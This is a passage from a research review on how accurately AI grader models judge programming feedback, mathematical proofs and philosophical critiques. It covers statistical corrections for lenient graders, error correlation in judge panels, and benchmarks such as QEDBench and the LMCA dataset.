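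Lee and colleagues tested the intervals on Chatbot Arena by estimating the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The 95% intervals contained the human-judged win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. They averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The correction assumes that q0 and q1 are the same for the calibration set and the new answers. It still works if the share of sound answers differs between the two, unlike some other methods, including the basic form of prediction-powered inference. That method adds the average difference between human and model scores in the calibration set to the new approval rate, and this difference changes with the share of sound answers. But no formula can detect from approval rates alone that a new model's mistakes have become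 more convincing. If q0 has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, the developer will report 70% when the true rate is 61%.

### Correcting many graders at once

Jain and colleagues based a regression on the same relation between approval rates and accuracy. They had 196 approval rates, one for each pairing of 14 graders with 14 models that wrote feedback. From these they estimated 42 unknowns, which were the accuracy of each model's feedback and each grader's q1 and q0. They searched by computer for the values that best reproduced the approval rates, with a penalty for departing from the values known from expert labels. The penalty weighted errors in q0 ten times as heavily as errors in q1.

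The regression needs expert labels because high approval rates alone are consistent with either strict graders and excellent feedback or lenient graders and mediocre feedback. With no labelled sets, its largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the minority veto's. With one labelled set it did about as well as the best voting rule, and with five its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

The regression's error of 1.2 points is less directly comparable with the veto's 2.8 than it appears, because 1.2 is the average of six errors and 2.8 is the largest of six. Calibrating on five sets left only one for testing, so each error in that average comes from a single set. A fairer comparison still favours the regression. Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled sets, even the least helpful choice of sets gave a smaller error than the best voting rule.

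Like the simpler correction, the regression assumes that a grader's q1 and q0 are the same for every model it grades. The six labelled models were similar in accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the regression would work for a much weaker model or one that makes subtler mistakes. The regression also corrects only the overall rates, so it doesn't prevent a student from receiving an invalid comment that all 14 graders approved.

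### Why more graders add little

A panel of graders is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If n graders' errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of graders has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Independent graders would achieve the same variance with fewer votes, and that smaller number is the effective number of votes:

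effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five graders whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as only 1.7 graders with uncorrelated errors. Adding more graders at the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The simplest panel is one model that answers several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited such panels on LLMBar, where graders choose the better of two responses and the worse one is often superficially attractive. The errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models, so five votes from a Qwen3 model were worth at most about 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model were worth 1.3 to 1.4.

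The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Across all the single-model panels on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the panel's accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that included the correlation between errors.

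Panels of different models make less correlated errors, but those errors are still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels that chose the better of two responses. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

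| Study | Panel | Graders | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

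In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if its models' errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors. However, developers need labelled data to identify the best model, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for those without labels. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members.

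In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies shared the most errors. The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding weaker models to a panel can increase the effective number of votes without improving the verdicts. A panel of six strong and five weak models had 3.8 effective votes but was right only 91.5% of the time.

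Some of the correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, accurate graders will all disagree with it, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation among their ten small-model graders only from 0.208 to 0.226. That result is less reassuring for the strongest models, because they disagree with so few labels that a few wrong ones could account for much of their apparent error.

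Graders with different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On the rating-scale errors about which Jev was most confident, three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

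Counting correlated votes as separate evidence also makes comparisons look too certain. If ten graders each judge the same 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. On one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that in 28% of such samples, one side was significantly better in a test on the 1,000 votes but not in a test that counted each pair once.

Even a panel with fully independent errors would keep any leniency that all its members share, just as averaged job ratings do.

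## University and olympiad proofs

Experts can usually settle whether a mathematical proof is correct by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Tests of grader models therefore have better reference labels for proofs than for most other reasoning. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite a finding that graders of competition proofs agree on about 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts. Partial credit leaves more room for opinion. When two experts marked 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7 for the same paper, they gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

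Software can check a proof with certainty, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. If a model does the translation, it can produce a valid proof of an easier or different theorem, and an expert has to notice the change. For proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, researchers still rely on expert readers.

### Seven grader models against 48 experts

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten fields, at the level of the last undergraduate and first graduate years. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts worked independently on each problem where possible, and a third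 settled disagreements.

The scale had six levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof that left a small point unexplained got 0.9, which was the pass mark, while one with a single contained mistake got 0.75 and failed. Experts gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it took an unexpected route.

Seven models then graded the same proofs using a rubric written for each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them. Drafting the rubrics may have given GPT-5.2 Pro an advantage as a grader.

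The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the graders. The rates at which GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick rejected sound proofs, and the entire last column, were calculated from the published figures.

| Grader | Pass rate | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | All proofs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 18% |
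| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 26% |

Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the grader closest to the experts in strictness, but its pass rate is close partly because its errors cancel out. It accepted 87.7% of the sound proofs and 39.6% of the flawed ones, which gives a pass rate of

0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.594 + 0.128 = 0.722

Wrong passes added 12.8 points to the pass rate and wrong failures took away 8.3, so the pass rate was only 4.5 points higher than the experts'. GPT-5.2 Pro misjudged fewer proofs, although its pass rate was further from the experts'. A developer who chose the grader whose pass rate was closer to the experts' would therefore pick the less accurate one.

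Llama 4 Maverick accepted about 98% of sound proofs and rejected about 25% of flawed ones, close to the rates of the typical grader of programming feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues. The other two did much better on flawed proofs, rejecting about 60%, but still accepted about 40%.

Such error rates also make it harder to tell models apart. The experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's, a gap of 9.6 points. If a grader's error rates are the same for both models' proofs, the gap would shrink to about 5 points with GPT-5.2 Pro as the grader and about 2 points with Llama 4 Maverick.

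### Why graders look lenient in some fields and harsh in others

The graders tended to score proofs higher than the experts did in combinatorics and lower in complex analysis. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4's average was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that graders reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, and penalise complex analysis proofs for omitting routine steps that experts don't require.

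A simpler explanation could account for part of the difference. A grader can wrongly pass only flawed proofs and wrongly fail only sound ones, so the direction of its bias depends on how many proofs are sound. If θ is the share of sound proofs in a field, then

error in the pass rate = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ

At its overall error rates, DeepSeek-V3 would overstate the pass rate by 19 points in a field where 40% of proofs are sound, and understate it by 10 points where 95% are sound. Its wrong passes and wrong failures would balance when about 76% are sound. The same error rates would therefore make it look lenient in a hard field and harsh in an easy one.

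The fields did differ in this way. In combinatorics, the experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, whereas the leading models did almost perfectly in complex analysis. Researchers would have to compare a grader's q0 and q1 field by field to show that it applies different standards. The result for complex analysis may rest on few problems, since only six of the 214 problems in a related check for published solutions came from that field.

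### Rubrics, model families and formatting

To counter lenient grading, Gonzalez and colleagues gave the graders a second, stricter rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. Under this rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. They conclude that the model mostly applies its own standard for a good proof, regardless of the rubric.

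The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion because the experts had graded only by the original rubric, so a model that followed the stricter rubric perfectly would have agreed with them less. The error rates are better evidence. Under the stricter rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of the flawed proofs, down from 38.0%, but failed 11.0% of the sound ones, up from about 9%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 35.1% of the flawed proofs, down from 39.6%, and failed 16.1% of the sound ones, up from 12.3%. Youden's J (q0 + q1 − 1) rose by only about 0.01 for both graders, so the stricter rubric made them more severe but not much better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

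Graders hardly favoured proofs by models from their own family. In a regression that controlled for the experts' scores and each grader's general leniency, Gemini graders scored their own family's proofs 0.033 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest such effect. Claude, GPT and DeepSeek graders scored their own families' proofs 0.002 to 0.014 lower.

Formatting had some influence on the more lenient graders. Mathematicians write formulas in a typesetting language called LaTeX, and a proof full of LaTeX commands can look rigorous even if its logic fails. The density of these commands correlated with the scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not significantly with those from GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.04). A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores, and some of that may be because better proofs contain more formulas. Formatting therefore explains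 at most a small part of why Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the flawed proofs.

### Finding a flaw without taking off enough marks

A grader can find a serious error and still give too high a score. One problem asked for a function that belongs to exactly one space in a family of function spaces. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that the proposed function also belonged to other spaces, so the construction failed, but gave the submission 0.5 for establishing part of the result. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to some submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message, which the experts scored 0.

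The grading procedure may have contributed. Gonzalez and colleagues required each grader to give its score before explaining it, so a model without a built-in reasoning phase could not work through the proof first. They also examined runs in which graders could write an analysis, sometimes before deciding. These graders still often described a substantial flaw and then passed the proof or scored it too generously. Graders showed the same leniency when asked for a simple pass or fail, so the six-level scale was not the cause.

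*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave students similarly generous marks. The study used 224 student answers to 14 high-school exam problems, on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Four models analysed each answer against a step-by-step rubric before scoring it. A second person re-marked 50 of the answers, and the two human scores matched 82% of the time and never differed by two marks or more. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the experts' scores on 37.9% of answers and was at least two marks off on 26.3%. GPT-5.2 was at least two marks off on 41.1%.

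Mao and colleagues examined why Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from the experts' by at least two on 64 answers. In 26, the disagreement was about how serious an error was. The model often gave credit for work that followed from a miscalculation, while the experts applied the rubric strictly. In another 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. Unusual layout or skipped steps caused the other 18 discrepancies.

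The same models graded AI-written answers more accurately than students' answers. Mao and colleagues had various models answer the same problems in the role of a student, and experts marked the results. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts on 67.6% of the AI-written answers, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 did poorly on both, at 37.4% and 25.9%. Students' reasoning was also less predictable to a language model, and rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap. Some of the difference may come from transcription errors, because software converted the students' handwritten answers to text. Either way, a developer can't assume that a grader tested on students' work will have the same error rates on AI reasoning.

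A small study at Princeton University, *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), found errors in the opposite direction. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded all 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem from a course on economics and computing. Two copies of o3-mini each proposed a grade, and a third chose between them.

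The two teaching assistants agreed on the quality of the solutions 86.7% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. The difference grew in the later parts, which built on earlier ones. The assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time on the last part, but the model agreed with each of them only 33.3% of the time.

When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real error but treated it as more serious than the assistant did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor. The study covers one problem and one fairly old model, so it shows that a grader model can be too harsh on proofs but not how common this is.

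The model's written comments were more useful than its grades. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked feedback without knowing who had written it. In the 81 rankings that included every source, they put the model's feedback first 28 times, graduate assistants' 25 times and undergraduates' 15 times. In the remaining 13 rankings, they preferred to write their own.

### Newer graders on olympiad solutions

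Ospanov and colleagues tested graders newer than GPT-5.2, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4. They used 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and most of the solutions contained deliberate errors. Graders scored each solution from 0 to 7, using either a reference solution and a marking scheme or only the problem and the solution itself.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for scales, in which large disagreements count much more than small ones:

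κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)²/49

Here O_ij is how often the expert mark is i and the grader's mark is j, and E_ij is how often this would happen by chance. A difference of four marks counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. The agreement between the two experts was 0.76. In the table, bias is the average number of marks by which a grader was too high or too low. All the figures are averages over single attempts.

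| Grader | Kappa, with scheme | Bias, with scheme | Kappa, no scheme | Bias, no scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.61 | +0.3 | 0.46 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 0.51 | +1.2 | 0.50 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
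| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 0.29 | +2.1 | 0.05 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 | +0.8 |

With the marking scheme, 18 of 20 graders marked too high on average. GPT-4o's marks were too high by about as much as those of a program that gave everything full marks. Without the scheme, 11 of 14 graders marked too low on average, three of them by less than 0.2 marks.

The newer models were not clearly better graders than GPT-5. With only 48 solutions, a difference of a few hundredths in kappa is too small to show which model grades better. The solutions may also be harder to grade than ordinary work because their errors were deliberate. The comparison does not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may grade much better.

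Reasoning before marking made a large difference for some models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had the marking scheme, turning on its reasoning phase raised its kappa from 0.29 to 0.61 and reduced its bias from 2.1 marks to 0.3. This makes it less surprising that the most lenient graders in QEDBench were Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, which have no reasoning phase and had to give their scores immediately.

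Averaging 16 marks from the same model helped a little. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa to 0.69, the highest of any grader in this comparison, but its marks stayed about as far below the experts' as before. Averaging did not help GPT-4o, which gave almost the same marks every time.

Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a method that makes the model argue for every possible mark. The model writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair one of the justifications is. To choose which one to rate next, the program takes the mark g with the highest value of

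average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where t is the round, N_g is the number of times the model has already rated g, and c controls how much the program favours marks with few ratings. Most of the ratings therefore go to the marks that still look plausible. Compared with a majority vote of 16 attempts, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from 1.4 marks to 0.3. For Qwen3.5-27B, kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57, but the bias changed from 1.8 marks too high to 1.0 too low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly improved. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which olympiads have but new research does not.

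### When graders are lenient and when they are harsh

A marking scheme can make a grader lenient because the model may look for each listed step and award the marks even when the solution doesn't validly justify that step. Ospanov and colleagues found that several smaller models agreed better with the experts when they had no scheme, and they suggest that the scheme had led these models to award most of the marks on every line. Without a scheme, a grader has to decide for itself how much credit a partly correct proof deserves, and most of the models gave less than the experts did.

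But a rubric doesn't always make a grader lenient. The model in the Princeton study wasn't lenient, even though it had both a rubric and the instructor's solution. Under that rubric, the grader gave each part of the problem one overall level and had to judge whether an error was "major" or "minor". QEDBench also used overall levels, but its graders were mostly too lenient, so the rubric's format can't fully explain the difference either.

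Graders probably also find missing steps more easily than false ones. They can see that a step is missing without doing any mathematics, but they have to check the argument to find a false step written out in full. This would explain why models mark down concise proofs that experts accept and pass detailed proofs that experts reject. None of the four studies tested this directly. Researchers could do so by removing an obvious step from some sound proofs, making a step false in others, and comparing how the same grader scores them.

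Whether a model looks too lenient or too harsh also depends on the people who supply the reference labels. The exam markers in Mao and colleagues' study applied their rubric strictly, while the teaching assistants at Princeton accepted shortcuts and treated many errors as minor. A model that applied one standard throughout would look lenient next to the exam markers and harsh next to the teaching assistants. The two studies used different models and problems, so they can't show how much of the contrast comes from the human graders. Still, correcting a model's scores to make it as strict as exam markers could make it even harsher on coursework.

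## Philosophical and strategic arguments

Some questions have no answer that people can look up and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, call these questions "conceptual". One example is whether free will exists. Another is which plan for governing advanced AI would work, which nobody can check yet. Mathematicians, by contrast, can usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

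A grader who scored conclusions on philosophical and strategic questions might reward agreement with their own views. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that avoids most of this problem, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item pairs a position with a critique, and the grader scores how well the critique refutes the position. Two people who disagree about whether God exists may still agree that a particular objection to a particular proof of God's existence fails. The positions range from one line to long essays, on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, politics and the risks of AI.

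The dataset has had two main releases. The 2025 release contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings by six experts. The 2026 release contains 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The tests of the human raters described below come from the 2025 release, and the current model scores come from the 2026 release. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, rating a critique takes an expert at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

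### Seven criteria

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria. Centrality measures how much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that either X or Y would establish Z, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. Strength measures how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. The product of centrality and strength is the share of the position that the critique refutes.

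Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true. Clarity measures whether a reader can work out exactly what the critique means, and dead weight is the share of its content that adds nothing. The single-issue score is high if the critique makes one objection and low if it makes several independent ones. For the overall score, the rater multiplies centrality by strength, then adjusts the result for insight, clarity, errors and dead weight. An overall score of 0.5 means the critique poses a serious problem for the position and has no very obvious answer.

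One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers consider impossible. According to one critique, the argument is logically valid, but its first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 called this critique "devastating" and gave it 0.9 overall, with 1 for clarity, 1 for single issue and 0 for dead weight. It also gave 0.9 for the product of centrality and strength, so it must have scored each of them at 0.9 or higher.

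A grader doesn't need to think much about the position to see that this critique is clear, makes one objection and contains no padding. It is also easy to see that the objection is central, because a hidden "ought" in the premise would ruin the derivation. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the premise says and how the argument uses it. A grader who lets clarity and focus influence the score for strength will overrate well-written objections that fail. This is the halo effect seen in job ratings.

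The rubric is designed to prevent several such shortcuts. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", gets no credit for strength. Neither does a general complaint that the position doesn't justify its claims. A critique with nine bad arguments and one good one keeps the strength of the good one but loses marks for correctness. An accurate objection to a minor detail can get 1 for correctness but almost nothing overall.

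Raters often can't tell how to divide a critique's weakness between centrality and strength. Suppose a critique says that approval voting fails an extremely important test, but the test is unimportant. One rater may say the critique makes a central claim and fails to establish it, while another may say it establishes an unimportant claim. Both should arrive at the same low product of centrality and strength, so the researchers compare only the products.

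### Measuring the distance from the experts

For most critiques, the distance between a grader's scores and an expert's is a weighted sum of absolute differences:

distance = 0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

If the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, equally, because the other scores mean little for a critique that the expert can't understand. If the experts had given the is/ought critique 0 overall and 0 for the product, and had agreed with Claude Opus 4 on everything else, the distance would be 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63.

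A grader can lower its mean squared error by avoiding extreme scores. Suppose every expert score is 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80% of the time. If the model answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although its judgment is no better. On the 2025 release, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a program that gave every critique the average expert score, a little over 0.3.

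The researchers therefore also measured whether models could rank critiques of the same position. They weighted each ranking mistake in proportion to the gap between the expert's scores. If an expert gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, preferring the wrong one counts as an error of 0.02, and rating them equal counts as 0.01. Random scores had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best of about 40 models. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than random scores.

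Turning on a model's reasoning phase made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. On olympiad proofs, however, it had doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's agreement with the experts. The researchers suspect that developers train the reasoning phase mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy. But the researchers also asked models to think step by step before scoring, so even models without a reasoning phase could reason in writing.

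### What discussion changed

To measure how far experts agree, the researchers chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. The raters gave their first scores without seeing one another's. They then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and revised their scores. To discourage deference, their instructions were to change a score only because of an argument about the critique, never merely because others disagreed.

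The table shows the average distance from the final average score, using the weighted distance above. The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest.

| Scores | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' first scores | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Raters' final scores | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the 23 shared critiques, one person's first scores were almost as far from the final average as GPT-5's. But with so few critiques, the margin of error on some of these figures was as large as 0.07.

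The comparison also favours the people, because each person's final scores are part of the average they are compared with. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger than their distance from the average of all four. Using the average of the other three would raise the largest final distance on the full set from 0.069 to about 0.09, still well below GPT-5's.

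Most large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because someone had misjudged by eye what share of the statements were true, and the raters resolved these easily. In the great majority of cases, discussion brought every pair of raters to within 0.3 of each other. They even reached close agreement on the strength of a critique whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected. Group pressure could also produce convergence, but discussion can correct misreadings and miscounts.

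Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's readings implausible. Another was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom because nobody is actively interfering. The critique argued that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk. The raters differed on how persuasive this comparison was, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

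The third concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have considered this obvious objection, in which case raising it adds little. Their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

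Raters may be able to get much of the improvement without meetings. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her scores, and their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best grader models' grades while doing so, but felt that they helped much less than the rechecking. Meetings take far more time. Discussing 52 critiques took seven to eight hours, or eight to nine minutes each, so discussing all 1,461 critiques in the 2026 release would take about 200 hours of meetings with at least four experts.

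### The agreement ceiling

Epoch AI reports a model's LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Like rank correlation, it is unaffected by a constant gap between two graders, so a model can get a high LMCA score even if it is consistently more lenient than the experts.

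The dataset's creators estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible grader would score about 85. A simple model shows how noise in the labels produces such a ceiling. Suppose each expert score is the critique's true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with the quality. A grader that knew the true quality exactly would then have a correlation with the labels of

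r_max = √{σ²(quality) / [σ²(quality) + σ²(error)]}

If r_max is 0.85, its square is 0.72, so 72% of the variance in the labels comes from quality and 28% from rating errors. Two experts with errors of this size would correlate at 0.72 with each other, lower than the 0.85 that a perfect grader would reach with either of them. If two experts rated every critique independently, the highest possible correlation with their average would rise to about 0.92, and with four experts to about 0.96.

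If a model's errors are unrelated to the raters', dividing its correlation with their grades by 0.85 estimates its correlation with true quality. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.70 with the raters' grades would have a correlation of about 0.82 with true quality.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues at Redwood Research and Anthropic introduced in August 2026. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent. If a model gives A a probability of 30%, it should not give "A and B" 40%. A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Epoch AI notes that a second expert independently checked every DTBench answer, so the highest achievable score is at or near 100%.

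The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, the highest score was 73.6, for Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so a score of 73.6 requires an LMCA score of at least 56. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores were still well below 85, and they loosely expect models to start approaching the ceiling around mid-2027. DTBench has less room for improvement, because Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of its questions correctly.

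The LMCA part of the index measures how well models judge arguments, not how well they write them. To grade arguments that models write, Cooper and colleagues show a grader model the rubric and the human-rated critiques of the same position, then ask it to rate the new critique. They say this gives fairly accurate ratings, but an expert must first have rated other critiques of that position.

### One person's ratings

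Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 release. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 critiques have more than one rating, and at least 782, more than half, have only one. A model that agrees with the labels may be good at judging arguments, or it may share Cooper's views of what makes an argument good.

Three other experts each rated more than 100 of the same critiques in the 2025 release. The table compares how far their scores and GPT-5's were from Cooper's first scores on those critiques.

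| Expert | Critiques | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three experts' scores were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, although the margins of error overlap for Kastner. This suggests that Cooper's scores reflect more than personal taste. But Cooper and the three experts belong to the same research team and may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject. The researchers acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions.

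The team also chose the positions, one of which is a blog post by Oesterheld on probability and self-location. The raters disagreed about what its main conclusion was, which affected how central they considered an objection to one of its assumptions. Having a panel of outside philosophers rate a random sample of the critiques would be the most direct test of whether others agree with the team's labels.

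Relying on one person's scores also adds random error, which can make a grader look less accurate than it is. On the 52 critiques in the validation test, GPT-5's distance was 0.206 from Cooper's first scores but 0.169 from the experts' final average. If that average were correct, a perfect grader would still have been 0.126 away from Cooper's first scores and 0.079 away from her rechecked scores.

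Other researchers already use the dataset in this way. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares models with a single reference rater on 747 human-written critiques. It resamples the critiques to give a confidence interval for each model's average distance from the rater's scores, but resampling can't reveal a consistent bias in those scores. The tests also show that a technical limit can easily affect a grader's results. Most responses from one Qwen model ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so the researchers gave the Qwen models four times the space and tested them on a smaller set of critiques.

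### Training a grader on the experts' ratings

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported an attempt to teach an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate critiques as the experts do. The model reads a position and a critique and, without writing out any reasoning, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. If it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, for example, the rating is 6.

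Leaving out the written reasoning makes training easier, because experts only have to supply scores, not example explanations. In a small test before training, leaving it out raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

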